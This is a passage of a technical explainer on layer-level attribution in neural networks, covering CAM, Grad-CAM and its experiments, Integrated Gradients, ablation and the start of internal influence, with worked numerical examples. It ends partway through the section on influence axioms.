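# Layer-level attribution in neural networks: Grad-CAM, internal influence and layer conductance

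## What it means to attribute a prediction to a hidden layer

Layer-level attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. These methods score each number that the network computes between its input and its output, and a high score means that the number contributed a lot to the prediction. The best known method is Grad-CAM, introduced in 2016. Internal influence and layer conductance followed in 2018.

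Most attribution work scores the input rather than a hidden layer. A saliency map, for example, colours the pixels of a photograph by how strongly they affected the label. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group attribution methods by whether they score input features, training examples, or internal components such as neurons and layers. They argue that all three groups use much the same techniques: perturbing something and measuring the change in the output, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation.

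### Cutting the network in two

A network computes its output in stages, or layers. Choosing one hidden layer splits the network F into two functions:

$$F(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad z = h(x)$$

Here h turns the input x into the layer's list of numbers z, and g computes the output from z. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) call this split a slice in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Each entry of z is a unit, or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. The split holds only if every route from input to output passes through z. If a connection skips the layer, z must include whatever that connection carries.

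Researchers first developed these methods for convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) represents the whole layer as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the filter, or channel. In VGG16, a widely used image classifier, the last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions, or about 100,000 units. The network's input images are 224 pixels wide, so one step in the grid corresponds to 16 pixels.

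The network's final layer produces one raw number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Attribution usually starts from the score, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores. With scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.73. If the "cat" score falls to 0, that probability rises to 0.88, even though the "dog" score is still 2.

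### Why researchers look past the pixels

A list of important pixels is useful only for the image that produced it, because the pixel in row 80, column 120 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and a patch of lawn in the next. Olah and colleagues add that a pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever". A hidden unit, however, applies the same computation to every image, so if it responds to floppy ears, one can ask whether floppy ears mattered for the label in each of a thousand photographs.

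Leino and colleagues tested the difference on VGG16, using five randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In separate tests, they removed pixels and units in the first fully connected layer in order of importance, and measured how the class output fell. Each test used two rankings, one computed for the individual image and one averaged over the whole class. The class-wide ranking worked almost as well as the individual one for hidden units, but clearly worse for pixels. The output also fell faster when they removed units, but that comparison is less reliable because they ranked pixels and units by different measures, and the units are much closer to the output.

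Some units also matter for more than one class. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) examined GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google's Inception family. One filter in an early layer scored highly on several photographs with different labels, and the relevant region in each was glare. A filter in a later layer also scored highly across different labels, and its relevant regions were red.

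A hidden unit does not necessarily stand for one nameable thing. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but even there they found many without a clear meaning, including some that respond to both cats and cars. A high attribution score for such a neuron identifies the unit but not which of its meanings contributed to the prediction.

### Gradients and saturation

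A unit's activation is the simplest measure of its importance, but a poor one, because it does not show whether the unit counts for or against the class. Most of these networks pass their units through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their activations are never negative. The weights that follow may still turn a large activation into evidence against the class.

The gradient ∂g/∂z<sub>j</sub> is the rate at which the output g changes when unit j changes slightly and the other units in the layer stay fixed. Its sign shows whether increasing the unit raises or lowers the output, which the activation alone does not show. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a first estimate of how much the unit contributed, called gradient times activation. The estimate is exact for a linear function such as g(z) = 3z<sub>1</sub> − 2z<sub>2</sub>. At z = (1, 4), the units contribute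 3 and −8, which sum to the output of −5.

Real networks are nonlinear, and a gradient describes a function only near one point. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a small example where gradient times activation fails. A hidden unit computes y = 2x, and the output is min(y, 1), which rises with y until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. (Their text prints max instead of min, but their numbers hold only for min.) At x = 1, the unit's activation is 2 and the output is 1. The gradient of the output with respect to y is zero there, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though the output depends only on y and would be 0 if y were 0.

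This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in practice. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports an experiment on the Inception network that gradually raised an image's pixel intensities from zero to their true values. The score of the top class rose early and then levelled off, even before softmax. Activations in intermediate layers also levelled off. A gradient taken at the finished image can therefore be close to zero either because the output no longer responds to the unit or because the unit no longer responds to the image. The paper's hypothesis is that training causes the flatness because, once a network has learned a feature well, a typical image lies far from the point where the decision would change.

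### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole route instead of at its end. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a second input x′, the baseline, which represents the absence of a signal. For images they use a black picture and for text a vector of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from baseline to input and credits input feature i with

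$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes. In the saturated example, F(x) = min(2x, 1), the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and zero over the second half. The average gradient is 1 and x changes by 1, so x receives the full credit of 1.

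Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions sum to the change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the line from x′ to x is the sum over features of (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) times the gradient for feature i. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output, and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5 per cent. They advise checking the sum of the attributions against the change in the output and adding more points if the two don't match.

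Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the division depends on the baseline, using the function x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half. From (1, 0), the second feature receives everything. Each attribution is correct for its baseline. The first feature receives nothing in the second case because it does not change between the baseline and the input. For the same reason, a pixel that is black in the photograph always scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network relies on its being dark. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) makes the general point that each choice of baseline involves its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

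One principle behind Integrated Gradients, set out by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that two networks with identical outputs on every input must receive identical attributions, however they compute those outputs. This is reasonable for input features, but it cannot hold in general for hidden units, because two such networks may have entirely different units. A hidden unit's score therefore describes one particular implementation, which is what someone studying how a network reached its answer wants.

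### Removing a unit

A more direct way to test whether a unit matters is ablation, which means replacing its activation, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value. Leino and colleagues set units to zero, while Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, set each unit to its activation on the baseline input. If a unit's activation is 5 on both the baseline and the photograph, their method leaves the output unchanged, while zeroing the unit could change it a great deal. Any replacement may also create a combination of activations that did not occur in training, in which case part of the change in output is due to the unusual combination.

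Ablation and attribution can disagree even when both are computed exactly. For example, a layer might have two units, both at 1 on the input and at 0 on the baseline, with Integrated Gradients applied to g along the straight line between those two states.

| Output computed from the units | Gradient times activation, each unit | Drop when one unit is set to 0 | Drop when both are set to 0 | Integrated Gradients, each unit |
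|---|---|---|---|---|
| z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| min(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the product, both units are necessary. Removing either one eliminates the whole output, so the two separate drops add up to twice the output. In the capped sum, either unit is sufficient by itself, so removing one has no effect. Integrated Gradients attributes one half to each unit in both functions, and so does not distinguish a necessary unit from a redundant one. Shrikumar and colleagues state that attributions satisfying completeness sum to the effect of resetting every unit in the layer to its baseline activation, but that this equality need not hold for a subset of units. An attribution of one half is therefore a share of the total effect, and does not predict the effect of removing that unit alone.

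### Which unit, which place, which layer

Attributing a prediction to a hidden layer can mean finding out which of its units mattered, where in the image it holds evidence for a class, or whether it matters more than the other layers. People casually call all of these "layer attribution". Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a widely used attribution library, uses the term more narrowly to mean the contribution of each neuron in a given layer to the output.

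Internal influence and conductance are used to identify which units mattered. Internal influence averages a unit's gradient over a chosen set of inputs, and conductance measures how much of the Integrated Gradients attribution flows through the unit. Leino and colleagues stress the difference between influence, which is sensitivity, and attribution, which is a share of the output. Suppose the output rises by 3 whenever a unit's activation rises by 1, but the activation stays constant along the whole path from baseline to input. The unit's influence is 3 and its conductance is zero.

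*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method designed to locate the evidence for a prediction. It weights each feature map by its average gradient and adds the maps together, which leaves one number per position and no record of which filter supplied it. Users then stretch this small grid over the photograph and read it as a heatmap. The scores come from a hidden layer, but people use them to interpret the image, which explains why Captum files Grad-CAM under layer attribution while Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods for input features.

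In all three methods, the user chooses the layer beforehand, and none of them was designed to find out which layer matters most. In PyTorch's tutorial *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), for example, the reader must name a specific convolution inside the network before running Grad-CAM. Adding up the scores in each layer does not produce a ranking either. Conductance satisfies completeness at every layer that forms a full cut through the network, so the scores at each such layer have the same total, F(x) − F(x′). Internal influence has no fixed total, but its scale is arbitrary, because halving all the activations in a layer and doubling the weights that follow doubles every gradient at that layer without changing the function the network computes.

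Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. They also found that their heatmaps separated classes less well at shallower layers of ResNets, a family of very deep image classifiers. This finding concerns where the heatmaps are useful, and the early layers might still be indispensable to the prediction, since every later layer's activations are computed from theirs.

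## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM, 2015 to 2017

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure. There, CAM divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM extends this to almost any convolutional network, where the division is only approximate.

### Class activation mapping

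Image classifiers of the early 2010s usually ended in fully connected layers. Every unit in these layers takes input from every position of the layer before, so their activations no longer show where in the image the evidence was. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used a simpler ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average over all positions, and each class score is a weighted sum of those averages. Other researchers had used this pooling to prevent overfitting. Zhou and colleagues showed that it also lets researchers trace a class score back to places in the image.

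Write A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> for the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> for the weight that connects the map's average to class c, and Z for the number of positions. The class score is then

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Both expressions add up the same products, but the left-hand one averages each map first, while the right-hand one first combines all the maps at each position. The sum in the right-hand brackets is CAM's value for that position, and the class score is the average of these values over all positions. The formula omits the bias, a constant that an output layer normally adds. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and found that this hardly affected accuracy.

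CAM is exact because everything after the last convolutional layer is linear, and gradient times activation is exact for a linear function. But it is exact only at that layer. Each activation there depends on a region of the photograph much wider than one grid cell, so stretching the map over the photograph assumes that each activation mostly reflects what lies directly beneath it.

The maps often looked sensible. For a photograph of a dome, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. For the briard, a breed of dog, the map highlighted the head. Zhou and colleagues also used the output weights to rank the filters for each class. The highest-ranked filters for "Lakeland terrier" included detectors of dog faces and body fur. A class's ranking is the same for every photograph because the weights do not depend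 on the image.

Most networks did not have the required final layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify them. They removed the layers after VGG16's last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, the pooling step and an output layer, and retrained the network on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. For AlexNet, an older classifier, it rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9. The method therefore explained the modified network, which was usually slightly less accurate than the original.

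### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for retraining by replacing CAM's fixed output weights with gradients, which any differentiable network can supply. The user picks a class c and a convolutional layer, runs the image through the network, and then propagates the gradient of the class score back to that layer. This gives every feature map a grid of gradients of the same size as the map. Averaging the grid produces one weight per map:

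$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 for display. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

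A layer with two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that the activations and the gradients of the class score are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients for the first map sum to 1 over four positions, so its weight is 0.25. Those for the second map sum to −2, so its weight is −0.5. The weighted sum and the final heatmap are

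$$0.25\,A^1-0.5\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^c=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap marks the upper-left and lower-right positions as equally strong evidence for the class. The second filter responded at the upper right and has a negative weight, so that position counts against the class and the ReLU sets its score to zero. The lower-right position scores 1 even though the gradient of the first map is zero there, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in the map. Later methods were designed to correct this.

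Grad-CAM computes gradients only at the input image, so saturation can make a feature map's weight close to zero even if the network relied on that map.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only the evidence in favour of a class, and they expected negative positions to belong to other objects in the picture. In a variant of the ImageNet localisation test described below, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Part of that increase may come from the rescaling. If software stretches the sum in the example to run from 0 to 1, the −1 becomes 0 and the lower-left value rises from 0 to 0.5, so a position with no evidence either way looks half as important as the best ones. Using the largest gradient instead of the average barely changed the error, which was 59.96 per cent.

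### Why it reduces to CAM

On a network with CAM's ending, the two methods give the same map up to a constant. The class score there is the weighted sum of the maps' averages, so raising one activation A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> by 1 raises its map's average by 1/Z and the class score by w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>/Z:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}\quad\text{for every } i,j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

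The gradient is the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore CAM's map divided by Z, and rescaling for display removes this constant. Zhou and colleagues define the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which makes Grad-CAM's weights equal to CAM's. The only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM applies a ReLU.

For example, the same two feature maps have averages of 2 and 0.5. If the output weights are 1 and −2, the class score is 1 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Every gradient is now 0.25 for the first map and −0.5 for the second, which gives the same weights and the same weighted sum as before. The four entries of that sum, 1, −1, 0 and 1, add up to the class score. After the ReLU they add up to 2, so even here the total of the displayed heatmap no longer equals the score. In other kinds of network, the entries may not add up to the score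 even before the ReLU.

GoogLeNet already ends in the layers that CAM requires. In the final version of their paper, from 2019, Selvaraju and colleagues list the same top-1 localisation error for CAM and Grad-CAM on this network, 60.09 per cent, which Zhou and colleagues had also published for CAM. The algebra predicts this match, but the two methods probably weren't measured separately, because the two papers describe different thresholds for turning a heatmap into a box, and that alone would normally shift the result a little.

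### The last convolutional layer and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM can run at any convolutional layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues tried several before settling on the last. They computed heatmaps for the class "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, and found that the heatmaps located the cat less well the closer the layer was to the input. They attribute this to early filters responding to small local features, which matter mainly to the layers that follow. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight, which suits a filter for cat faces better than a filter for edges, because the edge filter is active all over the picture.

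The maps changed more abruptly between layers in ResNets, which consist of groups of layers separated by steps that shrink the grid. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from anywhere in the last group located both the cat and the dog in a test photograph, and neighbouring layers gave similar maps. The maps changed sharply across a shrinking step, and those from the earlier groups failed to locate the animals. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed similar trends. The team made all these comparisons by looking at example images.

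Another reason to apply Grad-CAM near the output is that it treats the layers after the chosen one as linear. In a CAM network, the layers after the last convolutional layer are exactly linear. In VGG16, that layer is followed by fully connected layers with ReLUs, so the approximation is already imperfect there, and each additional layer can make it worse.

The drawback of the last layer is its low resolution. VGG16's 14 by 14 grid gives the heatmap only 196 values for a photograph of about 50,000 pixels. Enlarging the heatmap produces smooth coloured blobs without adding information. Selvaraju and colleagues encountered this limit when they used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to an object. Bicycles did not show up in the maps, possibly because their frames are too thin for the grid. In a picture of two people, the maps highlighted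 the faces and missed the clothes, which the team attributed to faces being the most distinctive part. Grad-CAM maps still led to better segmentations than CAM maps on average, scoring 49.6 against 44.6 on a measure of overlap with human outlines.

### Guided Grad-CAM

To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined their heatmap with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that scores individual pixels. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, but sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. The resulting images show crisp outlines and textures but are nearly identical for every class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the image for "tiger cat" highlights both animals.

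Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation image. The dog disappears because its Grad-CAM values are close to zero, and the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain. Selvaraju and colleagues read the stripes as part of the reason for the label "tiger cat". That reading goes further than the method supports, because the detail inside the selected region comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes. The stripes would probably also appear for another class whose heatmap covered the same region.

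### Evidence against a class

The positions that the ReLU removes can be informative too. Selvaraju and colleagues recover them by reversing the sign of every gradient before averaging. In the two-map example the weights become −0.25 and 0.5, and the heatmap after the ReLU is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the upper-right position that the ordinary heatmap left out. The Grad-CAM paper calls such a map a counterfactual explanation, on the reasoning that removing whatever is in the marked region would make the network more confident in the class. Its example is a photograph of a cat and a dog. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but removing a dog from a picture is a large change, so the map is best treated as a prediction to check by editing the image.

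### Testing the maps against human labels

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a heatmap: localisation, which is agreement with boxes, outlines or other human annotations, and faithfulness, which means that the highlighted evidence affects the network's output. The two can conflict. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water and scores badly on localisation.

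Most of the original Grad-CAM experiments measured something closer to localisation, and some of them used Guided Grad-CAM instead of Grad-CAM itself.

| Experiment | Method tested | Result | Comparison | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on ImageNet, VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 56.51% error | 57.20% for CAM | Boxes drawn by people |
| Pointing game | Grad-CAM | 70.58% correct | 60.30% for c-MWP | Objects labelled by people |
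| Naming the explained class, 43 workers | Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% correct | 44.44% for Guided Backpropagation | The class requested |
| Judging which network is more reliable, 54 workers | Guided Grad-CAM | +1.27 | +1.00 for Guided Backpropagation | The networks' known accuracy |
| Covering patches of the image | Grad-CAM | Correlation of 0.254 | 0.208 for CAM | Changes in the network's own score |

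In the ImageNet test, a method must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the positions where the heatmap exceeded 15 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer is correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps a human-drawn box by more than 50 per cent, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The network's training data included no boxes. On VGG16, Grad-CAM had a lower error rate than a method based on pixel gradients (61.12 per cent) and c-MWP (70.92 per cent), which passes credit backwards through the network as probabilities.

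Grad-CAM's real advantage over CAM, and the reason for its small lead, was that it explained an unmodified and more accurate network. It ran on the original VGG16, which classified 69.62 per cent of the images correctly, while CAM needed the retrained network, which classified 66.60 per cent correctly. Grad-CAM got both the class and the box right for 43.49 per cent of the images, or about 62 per cent of those its network classified correctly. The corresponding figure for CAM is about 64 per cent, so CAM drew slightly better boxes once the class was right. CAM also had the lower error, 45.14 against 46.41 per cent, when the test allowed five guesses at the class.

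Another result shows that a method can do better on this test while explaining the class score less accurately. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value, the error fell from 59.65 to 58.19 per cent, although the change treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Most ImageNet photographs contain only one of the labelled classes, as the team points out, so a method can find the object without distinguishing between classes.

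These were strong results for 2016, but later methods localise objects more accurately. The comparison table in *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) lists CAM at 42.8 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet test and the newest method, TriLite, at 65.5 per cent. TriLite trains one branch to classify the image and another to find the object, so its boxes reveal little about the evidence behind the classification. Sabaghi and Oramas criticise CAM for covering only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head. This is a defect for localisation, but a heatmap that covers only the head may correctly show what the classifier used.

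The pointing game scores a heatmap by its highest point, without a bounding box. In its original form, a method receives the name of an object in the photograph and scores a hit if that point falls on such an object. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by computing heatmaps for the network's top five guesses, some of which were wrong. A method could reject a guess if the highest value in its heatmap was below a threshold, and it scored a hit if the rejected object was absent. They ran the game on a GoogLeNet retrained on COCO, a collection of photographs that usually contain several objects. Grad-CAM did better than c-MWP, partly because c-MWP tended to highlight arbitrary regions for absent objects. Because the correct answers still come from human labels, a heatmap that faithfully marks a coat rack counts as a miss if the network mistook the coat rack for a person.

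### What people could tell from the pictures

Two experiments with online workers tested whether the pictures were useful to people. In the first, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs from PASCAL VOC, another standard image collection, that each contained exactly two labelled kinds of object. They used each of four methods to produce a picture for one of the two classes, and asked 43 workers which class each picture depicted. The test covered 90 image-class pairs, and each picture received nine ratings.

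With two options, guessing would give about 50 per cent. Workers who saw Guided Backpropagation scored 44.44 per cent, so the pictures gave them no usable information about the class. With Guided Grad-CAM they scored 61.23 per cent. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM heatmap also helped with Deconvolution, a close relative of Guided Backpropagation, raising accuracy from 53.33 to 60.37 per cent in the final version. The experiment shows that the pictures depend on the class in a way that people can see. A picture must do this to explain a class score, but the experiment doesn't show that the pictures explain the score, because a method that simply drew the requested object would give even higher accuracy.

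The second experiment, on trust, compared VGG16 with AlexNet, which is less accurate on PASCAL VOC (a mean average precision of 69.20, against 79.09 for VGG16). Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so workers could not tell from the predictions which network was better. They showed 54 workers a visualization from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG16. The average score was 1.00 ("slightly more reliable") with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

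Workers could therefore pick out the better network from the pictures alone, but most of the effect was already there without Grad-CAM. With only one pair of networks, the experiment also cannot show why they preferred VGG16. They may have noticed that it relied on more sensible evidence, or its pictures may just have been tidier.

### Covering parts of the image

Only the occlusion experiment compared the heatmaps with the network's behaviour on a large set of images. Selvaraju and colleagues took 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC, covered one patch at a time, ran the network again, and recorded how much the class score changed. They then measured the rank correlation between these changes and the patches' values in the heatmap. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

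The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak. Covering a patch that ranks high in the heatmap is only somewhat more likely to change the score than covering another patch.

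Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself. CAM divides its network's score exactly among the positions of the last layer, yet its correlation with the occlusion maps was lower than Grad-CAM's. CAM also ran on a retrained network, which may explain part of the difference. Covering one patch can alter activations across much of the grid, and it creates an edge that was not in the photograph. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the label, covering one ear changes little, just as removing one of two redundant units did in the capped sum. Patch size also matters. For their illustrations, Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 because those maps looked both sharp and smooth.

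Grad-CAM did better on this test with a network that answers questions about images. Zhou and colleagues had already used CAM on a simple network of this kind. Selvaraju and colleagues chose one that multiplies the image's features by those of the question and passes the result through further layers, so it lacks the linear ending that CAM needs. Grad-CAM needs only a number to differentiate, and the team used the score of one answer. When the question was about the colour of a red and yellow fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" marked the lower part of the hydrant and the one for "yellow" marked its cap. In the final version, Selvaraju and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between Grad-CAM and occlusion for such a network, compared with 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation.

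Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with records of where people looked to answer the same kind of question. The correlation over 1,374 image-question pairs was only 0.136, so the heatmaps matched the network's behaviour much better than they matched human attention. They present this figure as evidence that the network had learned to find the right regions, since random maps would give a correlation of zero. The low correlation does not count against Grad-CAM as an explanation, because a network may answer correctly using different evidence from a person.

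For a captioning network, Grad-CAM starts from the caption's log probability. Selvaraju and colleagues again tested localisation, using captions that another system had written for particular boxes in an image. They checked whether Grad-CAM marked the same boxes when applied to a captioning network trained without boxes. The average heatmap value inside the box was 3.27 times the average outside.

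### Heatmaps for classes the network rejected

A user can request a heatmap for any class, even one to which the network assigns a very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues used this to study mistakes. VGG16 labelled one photograph of a volcano "sandbar", and the heatmap for that label marked the foreground, while the heatmap for "volcano" marked the volcano. The network had apparently detected evidence for the right answer but given more weight to something else, which made the error look less strange.

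A more extreme case used an adversarial image, which has alterations too small for a person to notice but designed to fool the network. VGG16 classified a photograph of a dog and a cat as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, and gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such attacks.

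This robustness makes the heatmaps less useful for understanding the error. Because software rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, a class with almost no probability can produce a heatmap as vivid as the winning class's. The low probability means only that the score for "boxer" was about 46 below the score for "airliner", not that no part of the image still supported "boxer". Explaining the network's actual answer requires the heatmap for "airliner". Selvaraju and colleagues also show this map in the final version, and note that it seems to highlight the background.

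### The doctor and nurse classifier

The best-known application in the paper used Grad-CAM to find and repair a fault in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues retrained an ImageNet-trained VGG16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each word. The network did well on other images from the same source, but its accuracy was 82 per cent on a test set balanced by gender.

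The heatmaps showed that the network relied on people's faces and hairstyles, and it had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The team then found that 78 per cent of the doctors in the training images were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90 per cent accuracy, and in their examples its heatmaps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

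This experiment gives more direct evidence about the network's reasoning than the localisation tests do, because the heatmaps suggested a specific cause and changing the training data had the effect expected from that cause. It does not show how much Grad-CAM contributed. Sorting the mistakes by gender would have revealed the same bias, and rebalancing the data would have helped even if no one had looked at a heatmap. The final version calls the experiment a proof of concept, which seems about right.

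The heatmaps also left people to work out which feature in a bright region the network had used as evidence. If the region covered a face, the feature could be hair length, a beard or something else in the same place. Grad-CAM's weights retain some of this information because there is one for each filter. In the final version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used these weights to rank the filters in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. They named the filters with an existing technique that matches filters to labelled concepts. For a photograph of a bookshop, the filters with the highest weights included detectors of books and shelves, and those with the most negative weights were detectors of sky, roads, water and cars.

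Pictures of bookshops do not normally show sky or roads, so the filters that detect them probably contributed little to the prediction. The filters' weights are average gradients, which measure influence rather than attribution.

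## Internal influence, early 2018

Each Grad-CAM weight is an average of gradients over the positions in one photograph. In February 2018, Leino and colleagues proposed averaging a unit's gradient over a chosen set of inputs instead. The set can be a single photograph or a whole class, so the same measure can explain one prediction or show which units the network generally relies on for a label. Leino and colleagues called the measure distributional influence, but it is usually called internal influence when applied to hidden units.

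### The slice, the quantity and the distribution

The user makes three choices before computing anything. The slice is the layer where the user cuts the network into h and g.

The quantity of interest, f, is the number that the scores explain. It can be any differentiable function that returns one number. For example, f could be a network's output for "cat", to find out why it labelled a picture "cat", or the difference between its outputs for "cat" and "dog", to find out why it preferred "cat" to "dog". Leino and colleagues call this difference a comparative quantity.

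The distribution of interest, P, specifies which inputs the average includes and how much weight each receives. It can cover a single photograph, all photographs of cats, an entire dataset, or the points on the straight line from a baseline to a photograph.

With f(x) = g(h(x)), the influence of unit j is

$$\chi_j(f,P)=\int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

This is the expected partial derivative at the slice. For a finite set of images, one runs each image through the network, propagates the gradient of f back to the slice, and averages the gradients at unit j.

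The choice of distribution P can change a unit's influence substantially. In the earlier saturation example, where y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), the gradient of the output with respect to y is 1 when x is below 0.5 and zero when it is above. If P is the single input x = 1, the unit's influence is zero. If P is the path from 0 to 1, the influence is 0.5. For a dataset of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, it is two thirds.

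P is a distribution over inputs to the network, even when the slice is deep inside it. Leino's team proved that averaging the gradients over inputs gives the same result as averaging them over the activations those inputs produce. Every gradient is therefore taken at a combination of activations that occurs for some input in P, whereas ablation can create combinations that never occur.

### Three axioms for inputs

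To justify the formula, Leino and colleagues listed properties that any measure of influence should have and proved that only their measure has them all. The approach comes partly from cooperative game theory, where researchers use such axioms to choose a measure of each player's power. They began with the influence χ<sub>i</sub>(f, P) of an input x<sub>i</sub>.

Linear agreement requires an input's influence on a linear function to equal its coefficient:

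$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i x_i \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f,P)=a_i$$

Distributional marginality concerns two functions whose partial derivatives with respect to x<sub>i</sub> are the same at every input that P can produce. The input must then have the same influence on both:

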